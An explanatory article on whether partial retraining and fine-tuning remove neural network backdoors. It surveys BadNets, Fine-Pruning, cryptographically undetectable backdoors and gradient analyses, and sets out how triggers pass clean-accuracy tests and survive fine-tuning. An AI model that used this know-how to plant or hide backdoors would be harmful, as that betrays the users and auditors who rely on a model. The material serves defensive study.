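# Partial retraining as a defence against neural network backdoors: cost, time and effectiveness

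## What a backdoor is and what counts as partial retraining

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants during training and that appears only when an input contains a pattern the attacker chose. On all other inputs, the network works as its user expects. Researchers have studied these attacks since 2017, first on image classifiers and later on language models, and some call backdoors "Trojans". Partial retraining is one of the earliest and cheapest remedies they tried. The user trains the network a little more on examples she trusts, hoping to remove the hidden behaviour.

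### A sticker on a stop sign

The US standards institute NIST (2025) credits the first attack of this kind to Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*. They worked with a network that sorts American road signs into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. To its training set they added pictures of stop signs with a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, near the bottom of the sign, and they labelled these pictures "speed limit". The resulting network handled ordinary signs about as well as an honest one, but it labelled most of the stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Gu and colleagues then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network got that one wrong in the same way. (They took the note down afterwards.)

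The yellow square is the *trigger*, and "speed limit" is the *target output*. *Clean data* means correctly labelled examples without the trigger. The *poisoning rate* is the share of the training set that the attacker altered. In *SoK*, a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) report that rates of 1% and 5% are the most common in published tests. Some experiments use much higher rates. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) rebuilt the road-sign attack by adding a poisoned copy of every training image, so half of the enlarged set carried the trigger.

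A trigger can be almost anything that a network can detect. The same 2018 experiments used a particular pair of sunglasses against a face recogniser and a noise pattern against a speech recogniser. The attacker does not have to falsify labels either, and in a "clean-label" attack changes only the inputs and leaves every label correct. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) points out that this removes the obvious mismatch between picture and label that a person checking the data might notice.

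### How the backdoor gets into the weights

A neural network is a stack of *layers*, each made of units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a number called a *weight*, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a fixed function. The weights start out random, and training changes them to reduce the *loss*, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones. The usual method, *gradient descent*, repeatedly computes the direction in which a small change to the weights would reduce the loss fastest and moves the weights a step that way. Each step is w ← w − α∇L(w), where w stands for all the weights, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient, and α for the *learning rate*, which sets the size of the step.

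Nothing in this procedure separates honest examples from poisoned ones. If a share ε of the training set is poisoned, the loss that training minimises is

(1 − ε) × clean loss + ε × backdoor loss,

where the clean loss is the average error on clean examples and the backdoor loss is the average error in producing the attacker's output on triggered ones. Gradient descent pushes both down. A low backdoor loss means a working backdoor.

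As Gu and colleagues stress, the user usually fixes the network's design in advance, so the attacker cannot add a separate trigger detector that someone might later find and delete. The backdoor therefore has to be in the same weights that do the legitimate work, and the defender does not know which weights do what.

### Measuring a backdoor and its removal

A backdoored classifier's *clean accuracy* is the share of clean test inputs it classifies correctly. Its *attack success rate* is the share of triggered inputs on which it does what the attacker wants. The table gives invented counts for a road-sign classifier whose backdoor makes it classify any sign with a sticker as a speed-limit sign. The test set has 1,000 signs, of which 250 are speed-limit signs.

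| Network | Clean signs labelled correctly (of 1,000) | Clean accuracy | Stickered signs labelled "speed limit" (of 750) | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As supplied | 950 | 95.0% | 735 | 98.0% |
| After a defence that works | 940 | 94.0% | 15 | 2.0% |
| After a defence that fails | 952 | 95.2% | 690 | 92.0% |
| After a defence that ruins the network | 610 | 61.0% | 30 | 4.0% |

A defence must keep clean accuracy high and lower the attack success rate. Either is easy to achieve alone, since leaving the network untouched preserves its accuracy and setting every weight to zero removes the backdoor along with everything else the network has learned.

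The attack success rate in the table covers 750 signs rather than 1,000 because labelling a real speed-limit sign "speed limit" is no evidence that the sticker had any effect. *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing* (2026) also leaves out inputs that already belong to the target class. The formula in the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) averages over the whole test set. The choice can matter a lot when there are few classes. If the successfully repaired network still labels 240 of the 250 real speed-limit signs correctly when they carry stickers, its attack success rate over all 1,000 signs would be 25.5%, even though the backdoor is almost gone. With a hundred classes of equal size, the distortion would be about one percentage point.

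Some researchers combine both numbers into one score. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large benchmark of attacks and defences, uses a "defense effectiveness rate": the drop in attack success rate, minus the drop in clean accuracy, plus one, all divided by two (a negative drop counts as zero). In the invented example, the working defence scores 0.975 and the failed one 0.53. The ruined network still scores 0.80, although it gets four signs in ten wrong, so it is better to read the two numbers separately.

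A low attack success rate also does not mean the network classifies triggered inputs correctly. If it classifies a stickered stop sign as a warning sign rather than the attacker's target class, the attack counts as a failure, but the mistake could still endanger a driver. Wu and colleagues therefore also report *robust accuracy*, the share of triggered inputs that the network assigns to their true class. *NT-ML* (2025), which proposes its own defence, holds that defenders are not responsible for restoring the correct label, but accepts robust accuracy as a useful measure.

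### What the defender has and what she lacks

A defender can end up with a backdoored network in three common ways, each involving something supplied by someone else. First, she may have her own clean training data but not the computers to use it, so she pays an outside company to train the network, and the company returns a backdoored one. Second, she may download a backdoored network from a public repository and adapt it to her own task. Third, she may download a poisoned dataset and train a network on it herself, unknowingly planting the backdoor. *BadNets* describes the first two cases, and *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) describes the first and third.

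The defender lacks different things in each of these situations. The customer of the training company lacks computing power. The person who downloaded a network probably lacks the original training data as well. The person who downloaded a dataset can evidently train a network, but she has no large body of data she can trust, and retraining from scratch on the same files will produce the same backdoor.

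For language models, *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) similarly distinguishes a defender who controls training and can inspect the data from one who only receives a trained model and has access to its weights. Partial retraining mostly applies to the second situation. Most of the research does too, since nearly 60% of the defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed act on a network after training.

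Retraining requires access to the weights, so a customer who can only send queries to a network on somebody else's server cannot retrain it herself. Liu, Xie and Srivastava (2017) make the same point in *Neural Trojans* about networks delivered as finished hardware or software components, which the buyer can retrain only if she can modify them.

Researchers usually assume that the defender also has a small clean dataset. In Wu and colleagues' tests of fine-tuning defences, it amounts to 5% of the original training data. Abad and colleagues call a clean holdout set a standard assumption in the literature, but they object that many methods require clean *training* data, which someone who downloads a model from a public site seldom has. They prefer defences that need only new examples of the same general kind.

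The defender does not know the trigger or the target, and may not even know whether the network has a backdoor. She can fill in the clean accuracy column of the table above but not the attack success rate column, because measuring attack success requires the trigger. If the network had no backdoor, any accuracy she loses by retraining it is lost for no benefit. Most of the papers in the review by Abad and colleagues do not discuss how their defence affects a clean network.

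The attacker, by contrast, may be very capable. *Fine-Pruning* assumes an attacker who controls the training data and procedure and can even set weights by hand, but never sees the defender's own test data. This is a sensible assumption for testing a defence, because a method that works only against weak attackers offers little protection to a defender who cannot tell how capable her attacker is.

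### Three ways to retrain less

*Retraining from scratch* means discarding the supplied weights and training a new network from random ones, on data believed to be clean, so nothing the attacker wrote into the old weights carries over. *Partial retraining* continues from the supplied weights and does less work than the original training did. The term covers three ways of reducing the work.

- **Fewer layers.** The defender updates some layers and freezes the rest. In the extreme case, *last-layer retraining*, she updates only the final layer, which turns the network's internal features into a class label.
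- **Fewer examples.** She trains on her small clean set instead of a full training set.
- **Fewer steps.** She stops after a short run, long before the original amount of training.

Using fewer examples, taking fewer steps and updating fewer layers tend to go together in practice, since someone with few examples will usually also stop early. But they are separate choices, and a result about one is weak evidence about the others. *Fine-tuning* normally means updating all the weights at a low learning rate, so it is partial in examples and steps but not in layers. "Plain" fine-tuning minimises only the loss on clean data, with no extra term that targets the backdoor.

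In layer-wise retraining, the defender chooses both how many layers to update and which weights they start from. *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (2018) distinguishes four procedures. Two continue from the existing weights and update either the last layer or all layers. The other two first reset the output layer to random values, then train either that layer alone or the whole network. The purpose there is the reverse of a defender's, because the network's owner plants a backdoor as a watermark to prove who trained it, and the experiments test whether a thief can remove it. The thief can use as many examples and as many passes through them as the original training did. If he also updates every layer, he saves nothing on layers, examples or passes, but he is still not retraining from scratch, because he starts from weights that somebody else trained.

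The starting point therefore matters as well as the amount of work. Liu and colleagues suggest in *Fine-Pruning* that a defender could add random noise to the supplied weights before fine-tuning. A little noise leaves the weights close to the attacker's, but enough noise erases what they contained, so the defender is then retraining from scratch. They leave open how much noise it would take to remove the backdoor.

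Authors do not use these words consistently. *Neural Trojans* uses "re-training" to mean continued training from the supplied weights. In *BadNets*, a user who adapts the classifier for American signs to Swedish ones retrains its last three layers "from scratch" and keeps the earlier ones. The phrase is accurate for those three layers, but this is still partial retraining because only some of the network's layers are retrained.

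Two other defences, pruning and run-time filtering, often appear alongside retraining. *Pruning* deletes neurons. The defender runs clean inputs through the network, records each neuron's average activity, and removes the least active neurons until accuracy falls below a set limit. This requires no training, though *Fine-Pruning* follows it with fine-tuning. *Filtering at run time* screens or alters inputs without changing the network. Liu, Xie and Srivastava tried a detector that rejects unusual inputs, and also a second network that reconstructs each input before it reaches the classifier, expecting triggered inputs to come out badly distorted. Such a filter has to stay in place for as long as the network is in use, because the backdoor is still there.

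### The argument against relying on partial retraining

The doubts about partial retraining come down to three premises.

1. Good accuracy on clean data does not show whether a network has a backdoor.
2. Retraining thorough enough to be sure of removing a backdoor costs what the defender wanted to avoid.
3. Retraining limited enough to be cheap often leaves the trigger working.

If all three premises are true, a defender who retrains her network a little and finds it still accurate has learned almost nothing about the backdoor. Under the first premise, an accuracy test does not reveal the backdoor before retraining, so it cannot confirm the backdoor's removal afterwards.

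That first premise follows almost directly from what a backdoor is. NIST contrasts backdoors with "availability" poisoning, in which the attacker tries to make a network perform badly at everything. Ordinary performance monitoring usually detects that kind of attack. Someone who plants a backdoor wants the network to pass the same monitoring, because otherwise nobody will deploy it.

*Fine-Pruning* argues that a defender would not retrain from scratch because anyone willing to pay for that would not have outsourced the training in the first place. This is convincing for large networks but much less so for small ones, which many users could easily retrain. For someone with a small clean dataset, the main obstacle to starting over may be collecting enough trustworthy data rather than computing time.

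The argument depends most on the third premise, and the early papers disagree about it. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) propose that if the neurons that respond to the trigger stay inactive on clean inputs, gradient descent on those inputs should leave them unchanged. However, their own fine-tuning experiments had mixed results, and *Neural Trojans* had already reported that retraining disabled most triggers. They reply that this earlier success came from handwritten digits, a task too easy to represent real image recognition. That is a fair objection to generalising from the result, but it does not show that retraining fails on harder tasks. How often a backdoor survives retraining depends on the attack and on how many layers, examples and training steps the defender can use.

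## Why accuracy on clean data does not reveal a backdoor

Good accuracy on clean data does not show whether a network has a backdoor. If a user draws her test examples at random from the inputs she expects in use, the share that the network gets right estimates its accuracy on inputs of that kind, but gives her no information about how it handles any other kind.

### Triggers outside the test distribution

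Liu, Xie and Srivastava call the distribution of expected inputs "legitimate" and assume in their account of the attack that the triggers come from a different one. Triggers from the legitimate distribution would turn up in the user's tests and lower the network's accuracy. Gu and colleagues took the same precaution in an experiment on handwritten digits. They checked that the bottom right corner was dark in all the clean images before using a bright pixel there as a trigger.

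Suppose two networks give the same answer on every input without the trigger, and let p be the share of ordinary inputs that contain the trigger by chance. Their accuracies on ordinary inputs can then differ by at most p, even if they disagree on every input that contains the trigger. An attacker can therefore keep accuracy almost unchanged by choosing a trigger that almost never appears by chance.

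Suppose the trigger occurs by chance in one ordinary image per million and the user has 10,000 test images. The probability that her test set contains the trigger is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or about 1%. If it does, it will almost certainly contain only one triggered image, and one extra error lowers the measured accuracy by 0.01 percentage points. A network with 95% accuracy already makes about 500 errors on this test, and sampling variation typically moves its score by about 0.2 points. To have a 95% chance of including even one triggered image, she would need about three million labelled images, and she would then have to find an error caused by the trigger among about 150,000 ordinary ones.

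The attacker, of course, does not have to wait for chance. He can put a sticker on a sign whenever he likes.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, describe a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank tests the classifier on applications it has held back, and the accuracy is as good as the company promised. But the company has built the classifier so that a tiny change to an application, such as to the last digits of the requested amount, guarantees approval. The company can then sell approvals to applicants. Random spot-checks will not reveal the backdoor, because applications with exactly the right change almost never occur by chance.

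The argument depends on the trigger being rare. If the trigger were a style of sunglasses that 2% of people wear in ordinary photographs, a backdoor that nearly always worked would lower a face recogniser's accuracy by almost two percentage points. The extra errors would all involve people in those sunglasses, so a user might well notice them.

She could also add her own triggers to the test set, but there are millions to try. On a digit image of 28 by 28 pixels, a black-and-white patch of four by four pixels can take 65,536 patterns in 625 positions, which makes about 41 million combinations. She might not need to try them all, because a backdoor may respond to patterns that merely resemble its trigger, but trying a few dozen would still rule out very little.

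### Honest and backdoored networks compared

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) gives a theoretical condition under which a classifier can learn a backdoor as well as the correct classification without losing accuracy on clean data. The paper defines a "memorization capacity", which is roughly the number of extra sets of irrelevant inputs that a type of classifier can memorise on top of the correct classification. A successful poisoning attack exists if and only if this capacity is above zero for the inputs that the attacker's triggers can produce.

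Experiments suggest that ordinary networks have plenty of room. The table compares networks before anyone applied a defence.

| Task and source | Trigger | Clean accuracy, honest network | Clean accuracy, backdoored network | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, Liu, Xie and Srivastava | A "4" in a printed font | 97.97% | 97.77% | 99.2% |
| Digits, Gu and colleagues | Bright spot in a corner | 99.50% | 99.52% | 99.4% |
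| Road signs, Gu and colleagues | Yellow square | 90.0% | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Road signs, Gu and colleagues | Picture of a bomb | 90.0% | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Road signs, Gu and colleagues | Picture of a flower | 90.0% | 90.2% | 93.7% |

The figures for the printed "4" are averages over ten backdoored networks, one for each possible target digit. The difference of 0.2 points is 20 images in a test of 10,000. In the experiment with the bright spot, the backdoor made the network classify each marked digit as the next one up, and the backdoored network was slightly more accurate on clean images than the one without a backdoor. Gu and colleagues also trained 90 networks that each turned one digit into another. The error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 points, and for some of these networks it fell.

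Even a user who knew the accuracy of the honestly trained network could hardly detect a backdoor from differences this small, since two honestly trained networks that start from different random weights can also differ by a fraction of a percentage point. Usually she does not know that accuracy. Gu and colleagues assume that she accepts any network that reaches a target accuracy, which she might take from her contract with the supplier or from a simpler network she has trained herself.

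A backdoored network can look good when a defender compares its accuracy with that of a network she trained herself. In the experiments in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (2019), backdoored networks were about as accurate as networks without backdoors from the same source, and clearly more accurate than the networks a defender could train on her own small dataset.

### Looking for skewed errors

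Some backdoors do reduce accuracy on clean data, and the loss can be largest in the attacker's target class. The bomb sticker backdoor lowered average accuracy on clean road signs by 2.9 points, but accuracy on speed-limit signs, the target class, fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. Accuracy on stop signs and warning signs changed by less than two points. The yellow square and flower backdoors also reduced accuracy most on speed-limit signs, by 5.4 and 3.6 points. Checking accuracy for each class is therefore more informative than checking the average.

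An accuracy of 76.3% is suspicious only to someone who knows that a network without a backdoor would have scored 88.3%. Clean networks are often much more accurate on some classes than others. When Gu and colleagues adapted a clean American traffic sign classifier to Swedish signs, it correctly classified 89.7% of the prohibitory signs and only 55.3% of the mandatory ones.

In *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2017) suggest counting how often each label appears among a network's wrong answers on labelled clean data. Training a network to give the attacker's target label whenever it detects the trigger may make that label more likely in general, so it should be over-represented among the errors. They tried this on a face recogniser that covers more than 2,600 people. The original network's errors were spread almost evenly over the labels, whereas the backdoored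 network's errors peaked clearly at label 14, the attacker's target. They report similar patterns for their other backdoored networks, but they present the check as a possible defence and give no threshold or false-alarm rate.

The check works when the attack causes extra errors on clean inputs and those errors favour the target. The attack was likely to meet these conditions because the attacker has a finished network but not its training data, so he has to retrain part of the network on artificial substitutes. This added 2.35 percentage points of test error on average. An age recogniser lost between 0.1 and 11.1 points of accuracy, depending on the details of the attack, while a network that steers a simulated car lost none. Its steering error on ordinary roads was 0.018 before and after the attack, and 0.393 when the trigger, a roadside billboard, was in view.

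An attacker who controls the original training can avoid most of this loss of accuracy on clean data. The digit classifier with the bright-spot trigger made about 48 errors per 10,000 clean images, compared with 50 for the one without a backdoor. A tester therefore has very few errors in which to look for a skew.

The user also needs to know how errors are distributed in a network without a backdoor. With thousands of faces, errors are likely to be spread across many labels, so a label that receives a large share of them is suspicious even without a comparison. With three kinds of road sign, every misread stop sign must be classified as either a speed-limit sign or a warning sign, and one of these errors will probably be more common even without a backdoor. Liu, Ma and colleagues could plot the original network's errors next to the backdoored network's because they had carried out the attack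 themselves.

A user normally has no such original. Liu, Xie and Srivastava contrast this with chip testing, where an engineer can check a computer chip for tampering by comparing it with a "golden" chip known to be sound. They add that people expect neural networks to make occasional mistakes, so a wrong answer is not in itself a sign of an attack.

The skewed-error check is still worth doing, since it takes almost no extra work once the test results exist. A strong skew is a good reason to investigate further, but an even spread of errors is only weak evidence that the network is clean.

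Researchers who build detectors mostly look for evidence other than accuracy. In *Odyssey* (2020), Edraki, Karim and colleagues assembled more than 3,000 clean and backdoored networks and found that backdoors change the shape of the boundary between classes and the distance between that boundary and clean examples. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, describes tests of linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. Some detected backdoors quite well even from the model's first layer. So someone who can examine a network's internals may be able to detect a backdoor that has no visible effect on accuracy.

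### What cryptography adds

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, some backdoors leave no detectable trace. In their setup, a tester receives a network and must guess whether an honest training procedure or a backdooring procedure produced it. The backdoor is *undetectable* if no efficient test does noticeably better than a coin toss. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem.

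The result depends on what the tester may look at. Goldwasser and colleagues define three levels of access:

- **Statistic access.** The tester sees only averages over the normal data distribution. A clean accuracy test is of this kind.
- **Black-box access.** She can submit any inputs she likes and see the outputs.
- **White-box access.** She has a complete description of the network, including every weight.

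"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that an attacker can plant a backdoor in a network from any training procedure so that a user with only black-box access cannot detect it. The proof uses digital signatures, which are codes that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoored network treats part of each input as a possible signature and gives the attacker's output only when the signature is valid. To find an input on which it differs from the network without the backdoor, the user would have to forge a signature. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of modern cryptography needs the same assumption. If they exist, no test set that the user could feasibly assemble without the key would reveal the backdoor.

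A tester who can see the weights might find the signature checker, because this construction does not hide it. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore give a different construction for white-box access, which applies only to a much narrower class of networks. These networks have a single hidden layer whose weights stay at their random starting values, and training adjusts only the output layer. The attacker runs the honest algorithm on the honest data but tampers with the random starting values. In one version, which uses cosine functions as neurons, telling tampered values from honest ones is as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Cryptographers also use such problems as the basis for encryption meant to resist quantum computers. A second version uses a more common type of neuron and relies on the difficulty of finding a faint, sparse pattern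 in random data.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, some backdoors are undetectable. Their conclusion that, under these assumptions, "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" is too broad, because most real backdoors could still be easy to find. They think attacks by data poisoning, the usual method in experiments, would probably not meet their definition of undetectable, because statistical methods can often pick out the traces. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the white-box proof applies only to single-layer networks with weights from a known random distribution. Most networks in use have many layers, and training changes the weights in all of them.

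*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends white-box undetectability to some deep networks. Even a tester with unlimited computing power cannot distinguish the backdoored network from an honest one, up to a small error ε. If the honest network is 99% accurate, the backdoored one is therefore at least 99% − ε accurate. The result again requires a first layer of fixed random weights, and the other layers must meet a smoothness condition. The backdoor is also unusual because it lets the attacker find two very different inputs that produce nearly the same output, rather than choose the label.

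Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that attackers who rely on poisoned labels alone cannot cryptographically protect the rule that decides which inputs count as triggers. If ordinary training can learn this rule from the attacker's examples, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can learn it in the same way. This helps a defender who has already collected triggered inputs, perhaps after an attack, but not a user whose test set is entirely clean. Kaneko also distinguishes reconstructing the rule from detecting or removing a backdoor.

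A backdoor can pass an accuracy test without any of this cryptography. The backdoors in the table above came from simple data poisoning, and most of them would have passed.

### Accuracy after retraining

An accuracy test after retraining has the same blind spot as the one before it, and comparing the two figures does not remove it.

A fall in accuracy after retraining does not show that a backdoor has been removed. When Liu, Xie and Srivastava retrained their digit classifiers on clean data, accuracy fell by about two points whether or not the network had a backdoor. They suspect that the small retraining set did not represent the full range of digits well.

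A high score on clean data does not rule out a backdoor. Gu and colleagues adapted a backdoored classifier of American traffic signs to Swedish signs. It scored 74.9% on clean test images, compared with 72.7% for a classifier adapted from a network without a backdoor, so a user with only clean Swedish signs would have preferred the backdoored one. On signs with the trigger, its accuracy was 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the other classifier.

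A defender still needs to measure accuracy on clean data to find out whether retraining has damaged the network's performance on ordinary inputs. To learn anything about the backdoor, she has to examine the network's internals or test it on triggered inputs. Since she does not know the trigger, the second option would require her to reconstruct it first and then decide when to stop looking for others.

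## Why training on clean data can leave the trigger working

Someone who fine-tunes a backdoored network wants the clean loss to stay low and the backdoor loss to rise. Wei, Liu and Zha (2024), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, write this goal as one quantity to minimise:

average of ℓ(f(x), y) − average of ℓ(f(x + Δ), ŷ)

Here f is the network, x a clean input, y its correct label, Δ the trigger, ŷ the attacker's target label, and ℓ the loss on one example. The first average is the clean loss and the second is the backdoor loss, both computed over the defender's clean data.

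The defender knows neither Δ nor ŷ, so she cannot compute the second average, and plain fine-tuning minimises only the first. In the poisoned training that created the backdoor, the backdoor loss had a weight of ε, the poisoning rate. Its weight is −1 in the ideal objective and 0 in plain fine-tuning. Plain fine-tuning therefore neither rewards nor penalises the backdoor, and any change to the backdoor is a side effect of reducing the clean loss.

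(The formula is a statement of the goal more than a recipe. The usual classification loss has no upper limit, so a defender who did know the trigger could lower the total forever by making the target label ever less likely. She would do better to give triggered examples their correct labels and train on those.)

Fine-tuning on clean data may not make a network forget its backdoor. A network that learns a new task often abruptly loses an old one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. But *Selective Amnesia* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work in which this forgetting occurred when the new task had similar inputs but different outputs. Fine-tuning on clean data instead trains the network to give the outputs it already gives.

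### Neurons that are silent on clean data

A network small enough to check by hand shows how a backdoor can escape fine-tuning altogether. It computes a score

s = x + w · ReLU(t − 0.5)

and answers "A" if the score is positive and "B" if it is negative. The input x is +1 for a genuine A and −1 for a genuine B. The input t is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. ReLU is a common choice for the fixed function inside a neuron: it passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose that poisoned training has left w at 10.

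On clean data, t is 0, so the neuron outputs ReLU(−0.5) = 0 and the score is x. The network therefore classifies every clean input correctly. When the trigger is present, the neuron outputs 0.5 and adds 5 to the score. A genuine B then scores +4 instead of −1, so the network classifies it as A.

The defender then fine-tunes w on clean data. The gradient of the score with respect to w is ReLU(t − 0.5), which is zero for every clean example, so the gradient of the clean loss is also zero and w stays at 10. More clean examples, more steps or a higher learning rate would not change this. Training the threshold of 0.5 would not help either, because ReLU is flat for negative inputs and the threshold's gradient is therefore also zero.

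Many training procedures also include *weight decay*, which shrinks weights slightly at every step regardless of the data. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a decay of 0.0005, applied to w alone, each step multiplies w by 0.999995. After 10,000 steps, w has fallen to about 9.5, and a triggered B still scores about 3.8. The trigger works until w drops below 2, which takes about 322,000 steps, whereas 100 passes through 2,500 images in batches of 256 take about 1,000. The attack success rate stays at 100% until w crosses that threshold, so even a defender who could measure the rate would see no progress before then.

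The same thing happens to any ReLU neuron that outputs zero on all the clean examples, unless the earlier layers change enough to activate it. *BAN* (2024), which proposes a method for detecting and removing backdoors, says that standard fine-tuning fails because clean data does not activate the backdoor.

### The Fine-Pruning experiments

Liu and colleagues tested this account in *Fine-Pruning* on the face recogniser with the sunglasses trigger, the speech recogniser with the noise trigger, and a road-sign classifier with a Post-it note trigger. In the road-sign test, any wrong answer counts as a success for the attacker, which makes that backdoor harder to remove completely.

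They ran clean and triggered inputs through each network and recorded the average activity of the neurons in the last convolutional layer, whose neurons respond to local patterns in the input. Some neurons were active on triggered inputs and dormant on clean ones. A defender who doesn't have the trigger can't make this comparison, but she can prune the neurons that are least active on clean data. Pruning first removes neurons that are inactive on both kinds of input, affecting neither the legitimate task nor the backdoor. It then removes the neurons that respond only to the trigger, and finally the ones required for the legitimate task.

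Liu and colleagues had to delete 68% to 82% of the layer before attack success fell sharply. When they stopped pruning after clean accuracy had fallen by about four points, pruning alone had reduced attack success to 0% for faces, 13% for speech and 35% for road signs. They then compared fine-tuning alone with fine-tuning after pruning.

| Network | Attack success as supplied | After fine-tuning | After pruning, then fine-tuning | Clean accuracy (same order) |
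|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% | 0% | 0% | 97.8%, 97.8%, 97.8% |
| Speech | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% | 99.0%, 99.0%, 98.8% |
| Road signs | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% | 84.9%, 85.7%, 87.3% |

The speech and road-sign results roughly fit the idea that silent neurons held much of the backdoor. Fine-tuning alone left much of it in place, and deleting the silent neurons first removed far more. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on clean road signs, but the trigger still worked on more than nine signs in ten.

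Liu and colleagues use the face network to illustrate the silent neurons, and the backdoor neurons stand out clearly in their plot. If gradient descent cannot change those neurons, fine-tuning should have failed on this network too. But it removed the backdoor completely, and Liu and colleagues do not explain why.

The neurons may have responded strongly to a few clean faces despite their low average activation, and each of those faces would produce a gradient. Alternatively, the rest of the network may have changed around them. The toy network can show how this would work if it has a second trainable weight, a, which starts at 1 and makes the score a·x + w · ReLU(t − 0.5). With the standard logistic loss, training on clean data keeps raising a, because a larger a makes the network more confident in answers that are already right. Once a passes 5, a triggered B has a negative score and the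 attack fails. This takes about 15,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01 with no weight decay. The backdoor neuron is unchanged, with w still at 10, but the legitimate signal now outweighs it. Something similar may have happened in the face network, though nobody has shown that it did.

### When clean and triggered inputs share neurons

A backdoor can work without dedicated neurons. Liu and colleagues also built versions of the three networks in which clean and triggered inputs activate the same neurons. They suggest that a backdoor could suppress neurons that clean inputs activate, or depend on how strongly neurons respond rather than which ones respond.

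Pruning by activity was a poor defence for these networks. In the face network, for example, the attack kept working until clean accuracy had fallen below 23%. Fine-tuning, on the other hand, ought to work better here, because clean inputs activate the neurons that carry the backdoor and so produce gradients for their weights. The results are mixed:

- For road signs, fine-tuning reduced attack success from 89.9% to 41.9%, a much larger drop than in the original network.
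- For speech, it reduced attack success from 78% to 52%, a smaller drop than in the original network.
- For faces, it removed the backdoor completely again, so the comparison says nothing either way.

Another odd result for the speech network is that pruning it before fine-tuning cut attack success to 0%, although the neurons that pruning removes from this version should play no part in the backdoor. The silent-neuron account does not explain why removing them helped so much.

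In *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, Veldanda and Garg (2020) trained the face network with the sunglasses backdoor again, using different settings. (Garg also co-wrote *Fine-Pruning*.) They found that clean inputs now activated the backdoor neurons as well. Pruning followed by fine-tuning, which had worked perfectly against this trigger in the earlier network, reduced attack success only from 99.98% to 95.97%, with clean accuracy at 97.2%.

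The simplest version of the silent-neuron account implies that fine-tuning should repair a backdoor whose neurons respond to clean inputs, but in this network it did not. Clean activity lets a gradient reach a neuron's weights, but the gradient changes them to reduce the clean loss, which may leave the backdoor intact. Overlap between clean and triggered features becomes a problem again at low poisoning rates.

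### Small gradients in every neuron

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023) measured the gradients directly in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*. They used a backdoored network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The trigger was a whole picture blended into a photograph. They fine-tuned the network on 5% of the clean training data for 100 passes. Clean accuracy fell from 93.4% to 92.5%, and attack success fell from 97.7% to 82.2%.

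They ranked the 512 neurons of the last convolutional layer by how much the trigger changed each neuron's activity, and computed each neuron's gradient on the first batch of clean images. The gradients were tiny for all 512, with no significant difference between the neurons that the trigger affected most and those it affected least. If the backdoor had survived because its neurons were silent, the gradients should have been close to zero for those neurons and larger for the rest.

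Training on clean data probably leaves the trigger working because the network already fits that data. The gradient of a classification loss is proportional to the error, so a network that gives the right label a probability of 99.9% receives about a hundredth of the correction it would receive at 90%. *Selective Amnesia* likewise argues that when the clean loss is already small, fine-tuning hardly moves the weights and so hardly disturbs the backdoor. The effect is probably strongest when the defender's clean examples come from the original training set, as they did here, because the network has already learned those images. New examples of the same kind would usually produce larger errors and therefore larger changes to the weights.

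This measurement covers one attack, one layer and one batch at the start of fine-tuning, so it does not rule out silent neurons elsewhere. Zhu, Wei and colleagues also report that most neurons' weights changed only slightly in overall size over the whole run. This is weaker evidence, because the weights can change direction without changing in overall size.

The remedy depends on why the backdoor survives. If it is in neurons that stay silent on clean data, a higher learning rate will not change them, but pruning might remove the backdoor. If all the gradients are small because the network is already accurate, a higher learning rate or a longer run could help.

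### A region where both losses are low

Wei and colleagues treat any setting of a network's millions of weights as a point in a space with millions of dimensions. Poisoned training ends at a point where the clean loss and the backdoor loss are both low. The "backdoor region", as they call it, is the set of nearby points where the backdoor loss is still below some threshold and the attack still works. Fine-tuning can move the weights to a point with a lower clean loss without ever leaving this region.

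To test this, they took networks with four different backdoors and fine-tuned each one on all the clean data they had, so that a shortage of examples could not explain a failure. They then drew a straight line from the supplied weights through the fine-tuned weights and measured both losses along it:

θ(t) = θ_supplied + t · (θ_fine-tuned − θ_supplied)

Setting t = 0 gives the network as supplied, and t = 1 gives the fine-tuned network. The values of t went up to 2, which is the same distance again in the same direction.

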